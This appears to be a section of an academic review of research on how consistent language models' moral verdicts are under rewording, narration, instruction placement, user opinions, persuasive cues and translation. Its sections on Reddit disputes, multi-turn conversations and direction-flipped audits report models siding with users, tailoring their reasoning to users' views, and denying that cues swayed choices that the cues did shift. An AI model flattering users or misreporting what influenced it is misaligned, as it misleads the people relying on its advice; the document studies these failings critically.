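The 2026 paraphrase rates are also well below the roughly 20% that Demaree-Cotton calculated for people, although hers is a net figure and comes mostly from changes in the order of cases. The parity argument's claim that some models are no less consistent than people therefore looks plausible for paraphrases. The evidence for that claim is weaker when the order of the options or the answer word changes, where newer models still show biases that people mostly don't share.

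## How far verdicts change with framing, narrator and instructions

Paraphrasing a case rarely changes the verdicts of recent models. Verdicts change more when the rewording alters which answer "yes" stands for, who tells the story, or what the user seems to want to hear. With some of these changes, it is harder to say whether the case is still the same.

### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to answer as a research participant would. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to a preprint of the paper.

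In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set the good and bad consequences of an act against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

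Omission bias is not in itself a framing effect. A model that always recommends doing nothing gives the same verdict under every wording, so the f/2 bound does not show that any of its verdicts are wrong. Many people also think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one, so the difference between acting and not acting may be morally relevant.

The second study, which had 490 participants according to the preprint, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. As a result, the phrasing of the question influenced these models' decisions even when the action was the same.

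This can reverse a model's advice, as an invented case shows. A nurse discovers that a friend on her ward has hidden a medication error that harmed nobody. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when she asks "Should I report it?" and 60% of the time when she asks "Should I keep it to myself?" Its most likely answer is "no" both times, but it favours reporting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second.

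The two questions also separate the two biases. "No" means inaction in the first question and action in the second, so a preference for inaction favours "no" only in the first, while a preference for the word "no" favours it in both. The 40-point gap between the questions comes from the preference for the word. Averaging the two results cancels that effect and leaves 40% in favour of reporting, so the model leans against reporting.

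The rewording adds no new facts to the case. If exactly one of the nurse's options is right, at least 40% of the paired answers conflict, so at least 20% of the advice is wrong. If she may do either, "no" can be a correct answer to both questions, because she has no duty to report and no duty to keep quiet. But a nurse who asks only the first question will probably take "no" as advice to keep quiet.

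Chance can't explain the bias, because random errors would favour "yes" as often as "no". The dilemmas can't easily explain it either, since people who read them didn't show it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma, so one badly written prompt is an unlikely cause. GPT-4o was an exception, which suggests that the bias depends on how developers build a particular model. Huang's later tests also suggest this, since the size and even the direction of the bias differed between models.

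### Retelling disputes from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on real disputes from 2,939 posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The posts dated from January to March 2025, which made it less likely that the models had read them in training. The models chose between five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other side was, everyone was, no one was, or the post gave too little information.

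A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 new versions of each post. Three had surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the point of view, and six added a sentence meant to persuade. Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions, and both thought all of them kept the central conflict. One reviewer found unintended changes in 19 versions, and the other found them in 8.

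The researchers ran each original post three times and used the most common verdict as the reference. The table shows how often the three runs were not unanimous and how often a new version received a different verdict from the reference.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after change of point of view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
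| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits cause no more flips than random variation does. But the first two columns measure different things, because three runs are more likely to disagree with one another than one new answer is to differ from the reference. Suppose a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their most common verdict only about 12% of the time. When there are only two possible verdicts, the second figure is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first.

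Rerunning the original posts should therefore reverse about 3% to 6% of verdicts on average. For GPT-4.1 the range is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% that flipped after surface edits, so the edits probably had a small effect beyond chance. For DeepSeek, chance could account for all the flips.

Some surface edits also changed relevant details. One edit that changed the verdicts of at least three models removed a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

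### When to subtract random variation

Some verdicts flip even when a model is rerun on the same text, so researchers have to subtract those flips to measure the effect of a rewording. If 24 of 100 verdicts flip when the narrator changes, and 6 would have flipped on a rerun, only about 18 of the flips are evidence that the narrator made a difference.

To find out how often the model errs, researchers should count all 24 flips. The f/2 bound holds whatever caused them, so at least 24 of the 200 verdicts are false. A user is equally badly advised whether a false verdict results from chance or from her wording.

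Subtraction can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a model answers "wrong" under two versions of a case, with "permissible" as the only alternative. The flip rate is

F = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A),

and the average test-retest disagreement of the two versions is

R = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B).

Subtracting one from the other leaves

F − R = (p_A − p_B)².

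If a rewording lowers the probability of "wrong" from 0.9 to 0.6, the verdict flips between the two wordings 42% of the time, while reruns of the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average. A shift of 30 percentage points produces only 9 points of extra flips. A flip rate slightly above random variation can therefore hide a large change in what the model computes, especially if the researchers measured random variation only on the original wording.

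If the rewriting did not change the relevant facts of the Reddit posts, a flip rate of 7.5% after surface edits implies an average error rate of at least 3.8%, and a flip rate of 24.3% after a change of point of view implies at least 12.2%.

### The narrator and the answer labels

Repeating the posts would account for about 3 to 6 points of the 24.3%, so changing the point of view had a large effect, though it is less clear that the point of view itself was responsible.

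One version retold the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other still flipped 21.3%, though it kept the story in the first person, removed references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?"

Both rewritten versions also came with new instructions and new answer labels. The models judged the original posts using the forum's abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", and the rewritten ones using labels such as "At_Fault" and "Everyone_At_Fault". Verdicts flipped only 6 percentage points more often with the third-person version than with the first-person one, so much of the narrator's apparent effect may come from the instructions and labels. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the original posts with the new labels.

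Retelling a story can also change its facts. In one example from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, an ex gave the narrator a gaming chair, and the third-person version changed "my ex" to "their partner". At least three models changed their verdict. Whether a couple has separated may well affect who is entitled to the chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewriting can subtly change how intentions and relationships appear.

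About 55% of these flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest were smaller changes, such as from "the narrator was at fault" to "everyone was at fault". If we ask only whether the narrator was at fault, the flip rate falls to about 13% and the minimum average error to about 7%.

A more direct test of the narrator's influence is to present the same dispute from each side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who did this with Reddit disputes and found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of them. This looks like sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. A model contradicts itself if it tells each person that the other is to blame, but it can consistently affirm both when neither has done anything wrong.

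### What narrators add about themselves

The six persuasive versions each added a sentence about the narrator or the other side. Three were meant to increase the blame on the narrator, for instance with a claim that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, and the other three were meant to reduce it. Together they flipped 10.8% of verdicts.

Friends' disapproval had the largest effect of the three blaming cues, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. But a narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong also increased blame, by 1.9 points, whereas a purely sycophantic model would have blamed the narrator less.

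Changing a single sentence in a post can reverse the majority verdict. In one post, a man's girlfriend gets severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, and when she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he questions her decision. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic", although he had done the same thing in both versions.

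Some of these cues are morally relevant. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds a fact about the narrator's conduct. Friends' opinions add some evidence about who was right, since friends may have heard both sides. A bare claim of innocence adds no such fact or evidence. But Gemini was also instructed to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", even though remorse can affect how much blame someone deserves.

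Edits that added claims of innocence flipped 11.0% of verdicts, about 5 to 8 percentage points more than reruns would have. If none of those edits changed a relevant fact, the average error rate across the original and edited versions was at least 5.5%. Some of the flips may count as justified, under the procedure for separating justified changes from unjustified ones, where the edit removed an expression of regret.

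### Moving the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict while keeping the posts the same. In the usual format, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In a second format, it explained first. In a third, they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions for a chatbot. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the verdicts under these formats agreed only 67.6% of the time.

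None of these changes adds anything to the dispute, so the f/2 bound applies more cleanly than it does to a change of narrator. Disagreement of 32.4% implies an average error of at least 16.2%. But the sample is unusually hard. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of GPT-4.1's four possible verdicts, so in half the posts its original verdict was that everyone or no one was to blame, and those verdicts flipped most often. Posts with a clear culprit, which are far more common on the forum, should produce fewer errors.

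The hard sample also makes random variation difficult to subtract, because verdicts on these posts would change between reruns more often than the 8.3% measured on the whole set. The largest effect is still too big to be chance. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on unedited posts, compared with only 11% of Claude 3.7's, even though GPT-4.1 almost always repeated its verdict when nothing changed.

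Extra reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict in all three formats 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3, the ordinary model it builds on.

### When nobody asks for a verdict

In a fourth format, the models received only the post, without instructions or a list of verdicts. Another model then classified their replies. The share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% on the unedited posts, and 21.0% of the replies gave no verdict. Replies tended to offer support and practical advice.

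Part of the fall may come from the classifier. When researchers compared it with two human raters on 59 replies, the classifier found no verdict in about 40%, while the raters found none in 15% to 19%. It agreed with them much better on the simpler question of whether a reply held the narrator responsible. But classifier error does not easily explain the direction of the change. Across the full sample, 775 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 100 went the other way.

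Free replies disagreed with the usual format in 55% of cases, but we can't halve this figure to get a minimum error rate, because a reply without a verdict isn't false. Less blame in a reply also doesn't show a change of judgment, since someone comforting an upset friend may privately think the friend behaved badly.

This complicates the view that the format of the question hides what models know. Huang found that models' free answers matched their ratings of the same actions fairly well, but Huang had asked them to decide. A model given only a complaint may answer a different question, such as how to help. If so, forced choices reveal a judgment that models leave out of ordinary conversation, and a user who was at fault may never be told.

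### The user's opinion and the last word

Conversations with several messages give a user more chances to influence a model. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 such conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had one consideration for an action and one against it.

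The simulated user presented the two considerations in either order, in one message or across two. In some conversations she also said what she thought she should do, mentioned something irrelevant such as the weather, or added a relevant new fact. Every conversation ended with "So what do I do?" A judge model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

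The weather did not affect the models' verdicts, but relevant facts shifted them by as much as 0.66 on average in the everyday dilemmas. When the user stated an opinion, the verdicts of the Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In single cases the shift reached as much as 1.5.

These averages compare conversations with and without a stated opinion, but in those with one, the researchers also replaced the model's first reply with a question about what the user thought. Comparing users who favoured the action with users who opposed it is cleaner. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a more favourable recommendation were about 1.85 times as high when the user favoured the action as when she opposed it. The ratio was about 1.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 1.02, which was not a statistically significant difference.

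Claude's verdicts may be steady partly because it is generally reluctant to change them. In the dilemmas about AI agents, its verdicts shifted by only 0.15 when a new fact favoured acting. In an everyday case, a holidaymaker asked whether to expose a resort's abuses, then reported that armed guards were searching guests' devices. Claude agreed that she should stay safe, but it pointed out that each of her messages had added a new reason to do nothing, and it still told her to report what she had seen once she got home.

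The order of the considerations affected all four models, including Claude. Reversing it switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Models tended to follow whichever consideration came last, but on average this was significant only when the two came in separate messages. Putting both in one message instead of two reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.

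Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, at temperature zero, so their results don't show how often a model would change its verdict on an identical prompt. Models hosted on a company's servers can vary even at temperature zero, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Chance does not explain the lean towards the last consideration, because random reversals would go towards the first one equally often.

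Halving the rate of reversals caused by order gives a minimum error rate of about 6.5% to 11%, but only if the opposite pieces of advice can't both be right. The researchers compare a model that reverses its advice in this way to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The comparison doesn't quite hold, because they deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, so both options may be permissible.

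A user's opinion and the order of her messages may also carry information. Her opinion can show what she cares about, which may properly influence advice on a finely balanced personal decision. If she raises an objection after the model has replied, the model may take her to be leaning that way. But neither is a reason to change a verdict on whether an act would wrong someone else. In one of the dilemmas, a user wants to buy cheap goods from a sweatshop, and her wish has no bearing on whether buying them would wrong the people who made them.

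Tennant and colleagues suspect that models also adjust their reasons to suit the user, which they call moral deliberative sycophancy. They used a second judge model to flag language that rationalized the user's view. Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, particularly in the model's next reply. It was also more common in the models whose advice shifted most. One flagged reply suggested that an artist think of a conventional job as a "patron" of her art.

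The evidence that models tailor their reasons is weaker than the evidence about verdicts. The judge also flagged such language when the user had expressed no opinion, and its instructions included the action under discussion but not the user's view, so it may have been detecting reassurance in general. If models do tailor their reasons, though, those reasons can't independently confirm a suspect verdict.

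### Pushing the same choice both ways

Testing a model with a single cue shows only whether its choice changes, and a model may be easier to push in one direction than the other. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) therefore tested every choice with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

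The choices came from three sources. The first was a set of choices about which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The second was BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, from which the researchers removed the answer "unknown". The third was a set of everyday dilemmas. The seven cues included a statement that "I personally would prefer to save" one group, a claim about a survey, and three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved.

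On average, a cue changed how often a model chose an option by 15.0 percentage points in the rescue cases, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in the everyday dilemmas. Rerunning the prompts without a cue changed these rates by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so nearly all of the effect comes from the cues. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one answer to a set of BBQ questions 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

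The differences between reruns are net figures, so they don't show how often a model contradicted itself. A model that answered at random between two options would choose each about half the time in both runs and still contradict itself on about half the questions.

A shift of 15 points means at least 15% of answers changed, but it doesn't imply a moral error rate of 7.5%. The rescue prompt asked which option the model would *prefer*, and BBQ required it to link a trait to one of two groups, with no option to say it didn't know. A model can change its preference between two equally deserving groups without contradicting itself. The everyday dilemmas come closer to moral judgment, and the minimum error rate on them would be about 6% if only one option was right.

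Some cues are also more clearly irrelevant than others. A user's preference gives no one a stronger claim to rescue, but worked examples are less clearly irrelevant because people often use them to show a model what a task requires. Models with reasoning turned on often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule, and reasoning more than tripled the examples' effect in both the rescue cases and BBQ. In the rescue cases, however, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure, such as emotional appeals, by about 65%.

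Models that seemed impartial without a cue were often easier to push one way than the other. This imbalance was significant in 44% of the rescue choices where a model at first showed no detectable preference. Some cues also backfired, with 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue cases going against the cue, many of them in GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Reasoning traces from other models suggest one explanation, since those models often objected to a cue as discriminatory and then overcorrected.

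Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. They checked trials from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, and in 78% of them the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. These denials can't all be true, because the overall rate of choices did change, but some may be. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 65%, most of the answers for that option would probably have been the same without it.

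On Sturgeon's account of undercutting defeat, noticing a cue doesn't undermine a model's justification for its verdict unless the model also believes that the cue influenced it. A model that sincerely denied this influence would therefore keep its justification, however much its answers depended on the cue. A reliabilist would still count that dependence against the model, and a user can't settle the matter by asking the model whether her opinion influenced it.

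## How far verdicts change with the language of the question

Translating a question replaces every word but should not change the case it describes. In recent experiments, translation typically reversed 15% to 25% of a model's moral verdicts, compared with 6% to 9% for paraphrasing in recent models. These reversals may occur because the translation changed the case, because the model is less capable in one of the languages, or because it reproduces moral views common among speakers of the language in which it is asked.

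### The first multilingual tests

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They asked each question 30 times per language and used every order of the three possible answers ("should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide"). GPT-4 usually gave the same answer when asked again in the same language. But in one dilemma, its usual answer in most of the other languages was the opposite of its answer in English.

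*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on driverless-car dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. The researchers translated 460 cases with Google Translate and presented each case with the options in both orders. The models' preferences, such as how often they saved the younger group, varied between languages with a standard deviation of 14.7 to 24.7 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B always chose people over pets in most languages, but it chose the pets more often in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. These figures describe overall preferences, so they don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

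Some of this variation may have little to do with language. When Jin and colleagues reworded the opening of each case in five ways within the same language, two Llama 3 models gave matching answers to a pair of rewordings about 81% of the time. A translation is also a rewording, so researchers need to know how often verdicts change between paraphrases before attributing a change to the language.

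### Flip rates between languages

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, counted how often a model's verdict on the same case changed between English and Chinese. They used 847 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 cases from a Chinese moral test, which they rewrote in the same first-person style. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged whether the narrator was at fault. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 13.2% to 36.5%.

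The figures are easiest to interpret for the four models that received only an all-English and an all-Chinese version. On the Reddit disputes, Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 16.8% of its verdicts between the two versions, o4-mini 17.0%, Llama 4 Maverick 20.0% and Kimi K2 20.9%. The researchers ran each prompt once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But if these models are as consistent across reruns as the ones van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on similar posts, chance would account for only about 3 to 6 percentage points.

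Many of these flips don't show up in averages, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. o4-mini blamed the narrator about as often in English (32.2% of the disputes) as in Chinese (34.2%), though 17% of its verdicts changed with the language.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar rates in *One Model, Many Morals*, which tested 13 open models in six languages. On cases from English-language tests, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish 18% of the time, in Russian 20% and in Chinese 21%. The revised paper includes two models from 2026, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but none of these experiments covers that year's largest models.

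### Whether the translation changed the case

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 translate the Reddit disputes and allowed it to adapt them to Chinese culture. It replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, which is harmless. But it also changed a sister-in-law who "lives at home" to one who "lies flat" at home. "Lying flat" is Chinese slang for opting out of effort, so the change makes her sound lazier. Two native Chinese speakers read a sample of the translations and judged that they preserved the meaning and the moral framing.

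The researchers also repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate. In the original experiment, models blamed the narrator 5.6 percentage points less often in Chinese than in English. With Google's translations, the gap was 2.6 points. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but the translator could have caused part of the shift.

Better evidence comes from nine of the models, which judged the same text of each story twice, once when instructed to reason in English and once when instructed to reason in Chinese. Changing the instruction reversed 19.3% of their verdicts. However, it may have changed more than the language of their reasoning. The Chinese instruction included "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which could have led the models to judge as a Chinese person would. Their reasoning in Chinese was also only about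 a quarter as long as their reasoning in English, so they may have considered the cases less fully.

Li and colleagues conclude that the language of the reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story. On the Reddit disputes, changing the reasoning language produced an average net shift of 7.2 points in a model's rate of blame, compared with 3.5 for the story language. But by their count, the two changes reversed about as many verdicts, and on the Chinese cases four models reversed more often when the story language changed. Changing the reasoning language seems to push a model's verdicts more consistently in one direction without reversing more of them.

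Another check is to translate the dilemmas back into English and read the results for changes of meaning, as Agarwal and colleagues did. A tester could also give the back-translated text to the model. If the model answers "wrong" to the English original but "permissible" to both the Hindi version and its back-translation, the translation probably altered something that matters. If only the Hindi version gets "permissible", the language itself is the more likely cause.

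### Whether the model is less able in some languages

Agarwal and colleagues also set a task that they could grade without deciding which moral view is right. They told the models which value should take priority, for example loyalty to a friend over the norms of scientific publishing, and asked them to settle each dilemma on that basis alone. GPT-4 answered correctly 93.3% of the time in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi. Guessing between "should" and "shouldn't" would have been right half the time.

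A model can fail this task by keeping the answer it gave without instructions about priorities, which might reflect a moral preference that the instructions don't override. It can also abandon its original answer when the stated priority supports that answer, which is hard to explain except as confusion. The researchers found that ChatGPT showed the first failure most, Llama 2 showed the second most, and GPT-4 did best on both measures.

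One of Farid and colleagues' examples looks like confusion too. Someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. The model called this explanation reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the explanation unreasonable, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. Those are reasons to stop, so the model seems to have lost track of what it was judging.

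Language also affects answers when no moral view is at stake. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reasoning tasks with correct answers in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models' success varied significantly with the language, and the pattern differed between models. Researchers could control for this effect more closely in moral cases by also asking factual questions about the same story, such as who owned the house and who paid the bills. If those answers stay the same across languages while the verdict changes, misunderstanding is a less likely cause.

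Jin and colleagues found that, for most models, the number of people who speak a language had almost no relation to how closely the model's choices in that language matched human ones. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text in that language a model learned from. Matching popular preferences about whom a car should kill is also a different skill from understanding a case.

### Whether the model reproduces speakers' views

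If models reproduce local moral views, they should agree with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as they agree with English speakers in English. Farid and colleagues tested this using dilemmas and native speakers' judgments of them, which two members of their team had earlier collected separately in each language. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. With two options, each right half the time, a program that always picked the same one would score 0.33. So the models' Hindi verdicts hardly tracked Hindi speakers' judgments, though some of the failures may have come from replies in the wrong format.

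Li and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea of borrowed views. In the Chinese cases, the original annotators' answers put the narrator at fault 50% of the time. On average, the 13 models did so in about 33% of cases when asked in English and 29% when asked in Chinese, so switching to Chinese took them further from the Chinese annotators' rate. These overall rates don't show whether agreement on individual cases rose or fell.

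The researchers also estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. These considerations ranked in much the same order across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers conclude that models keep the same moral priorities in Chinese but apply them more leniently.

Hindi may be an exception. When Farid and colleagues had another model classify Qwen3.5-27B's explanations, duty was the most prominent theme in Hindi, while explanations in the other five languages emphasised consequences. They note that this is broadly consistent with earlier research on South Asian values. But models also performed worst in Hindi, and a model may default to a familiar rule when a case is difficult for it.

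A clearer test would name the culture while keeping the language fixed. A tester could ask in English about a family in Chengdu and a family in Leeds, then ask about both in Chinese. If a model responds to local norms, its verdicts should change with the city. If they change with the language whichever city the prompt names, local norms don't explain the change. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards. This reduced the effect of language but did not eliminate it.

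### The foreign-language effect in people

People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read a trolley dilemma in a foreign language than in their own. Li and colleagues cite later experiments and a 2022 meta-analysis in support of this foreign-language effect. Agarwal and colleagues describe a common explanation, that a foreign language weakens people's emotional response to the case. Some research suggests that the effect shrinks as people become more fluent and comfortable in the language.

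The foreign-language effect would make both a Spaniard reading a dilemma in English and an American reading it in Spanish readier to sacrifice one person to save others. If they were instead adopting the values of the language's speakers, they should tend to move in opposite directions. Defenders of models can cite the effect as another human inconsistency, but to compare its size with the models' flip rates, researchers would need bilingual people to judge the same cases in both languages.

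Li and colleagues see a parallel between the foreign-language effect and the models' leniency in Chinese, but their own results don't fit this neatly. On the Reddit disputes, the four largest falls in blame from English to Chinese, between 12 and 24 points, all occurred in models from Chinese companies (Ernie, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1). If Chinese is the nearest thing these models have to a native language, a foreign-language effect should have made them more lenient in English. The pattern was much weaker on the Chinese cases, where only Ernie showed a fall of more than 10 points. These companies also train their models on a great deal of English, so the idea of a native language may not apply to them.

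### Which reversals include an error

In one of the Reddit disputes, a woman learned from her husband's background check that her brother had a daughter outside his marriage. Her husband warned her to say nothing, but she told her parents. Asked in English, the model found her at fault for violating her brother's privacy, but in Chinese it cleared her on the ground that she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family.

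Both verdicts are about what one woman did in one family. The family's customs may affect how much privacy a brother can expect, but they are the same whichever language the question is in. So if the translation kept the facts, one of the two verdicts is false. If the same holds for all the Reddit disputes, a model's average error rate is at least half its flip rate. That minimum is 8.4% to 10.5% for the four models that saw only two versions. Changing the reasoning language alone changed 19.3% of verdicts, which gives a minimum of 9.7%, and translation errors can't explain those changes.

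In another dispute, the English and Chinese verdicts could both be true. A couple who had lost their apartment were staying with the wife's sister, who asked them to stop showering together because it made her husband uncomfortable. The model's answer in English was that the sister was at fault for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. Its answer in Chinese was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

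What guests owe their hosts depends partly on custom. The post doesn't say where the family lives, so the model may have taken the Chinese question to come from a Chinese household. If so, it was judging a different household in each language, and the sister could be at fault in one and blameless in the other. A tester could add to both versions that the family lives in Ohio and follows American customs. If the model still blamed the sister in English and cleared her in Chinese, one of the verdicts would be false, because the customs would be the same in both versions. If the verdicts then agreed, the model had probably been guessing the family's customs from the language.

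## Whether a narrower claim of moral knowledge survives

A defender can admit that changes of wording, narrator or language often reverse a model's verdicts and still claim that the model knows some moral truths. She might limit the claim to clear cases, or to verdicts that come from a careful procedure, such as asking the same question several times with the options in both orders.

### Clear and ambiguous cases in 2023

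In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models MoralChoice, a survey of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with two possible actions. For the low-ambiguity scenarios, at least two of three annotators had to agree that one action was preferable. In one of these, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. In a high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

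The researchers put each scenario in six forms. The model had to answer "A" or "B", repeat its chosen action word for word, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. Each of these questions came in both orders. The researchers sampled five or ten answers per form and scored consistency as

C = 1 − (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₆) / 6,

where each D measures how far the model's probabilities for the two actions under one form are from its average probabilities over all six. A model that chooses the same action under every form scores 1, and a model that always chooses the action listed first scores 0. But a model that tosses a coin every time also scores 1, because its probabilities never change. The researchers therefore measured certainty separately.

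Most models chose the annotators' preferred action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. There were some odd failures, such as a scenario in which a basketball player can pretend that an opponent fouled him, where 11 of the 28 models chose to fake the foul. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, suggest that models have read many examples of people cheating in minor ways. The questions asked what the model would do or prefer, so a model could also have chosen the fake foul without judging it permissible.

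The survey gives less support to the idea that inconsistency occurs only in dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues found that models' consistency scores were similar for clear and ambiguous scenarios. However, their score treats a model that is undecided under every form of the question as fully consistent, so it can hide the instability one would expect in dilemmas.

### Whether reversals gather in hard cases

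Counting reversals directly gives a different result. *Consistency Is Not Validity* used most of the same scenarios to test Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model from 2026. Before any further training, reversing the options changed only 1.2% of the model's verdicts in clear scenarios, compared with 14.3% in ambiguous ones. The lower figure implies an average error rate of at least 0.6%, which is compatible with almost any standard of reliability.

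Other results support the same conclusion. The larger models that Oh and Demberg tested were usually right when the right choice was obvious. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a model's uncertainty across identical reruns correlated with how often rewriting a post changed its verdict, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of contrasting versions, and the typical model preferred the better version in 97% to 100% of pairs.

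A model can also be inconsistent in a dilemma but reliable once the context resolves the conflict. Libert and colleagues tested both ambiguous and resolved versions of their scenarios. In a scenario about disclosing financial data, GPT-5.4 was unreliable in the ambiguous versions but handled every resolved version correctly. Models from the Mistral, GLM and Llama families did poorly on both. A defender of the narrower claim therefore has to show, for each model, that it is reliable in clear cases.

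*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the narrower claim that models have moral knowledge in clear cases. The researchers put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before the MoralChoice scenarios. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would follow the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so some of the effect may come from adding any text before the question. The model is also very small. When the researchers asked whether everyday acts were wrong, unpleasant stories did not significantly change the verdicts of GPT-4.1, the largest model they tested.

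### Whether knowledge of clear cases is worth the name

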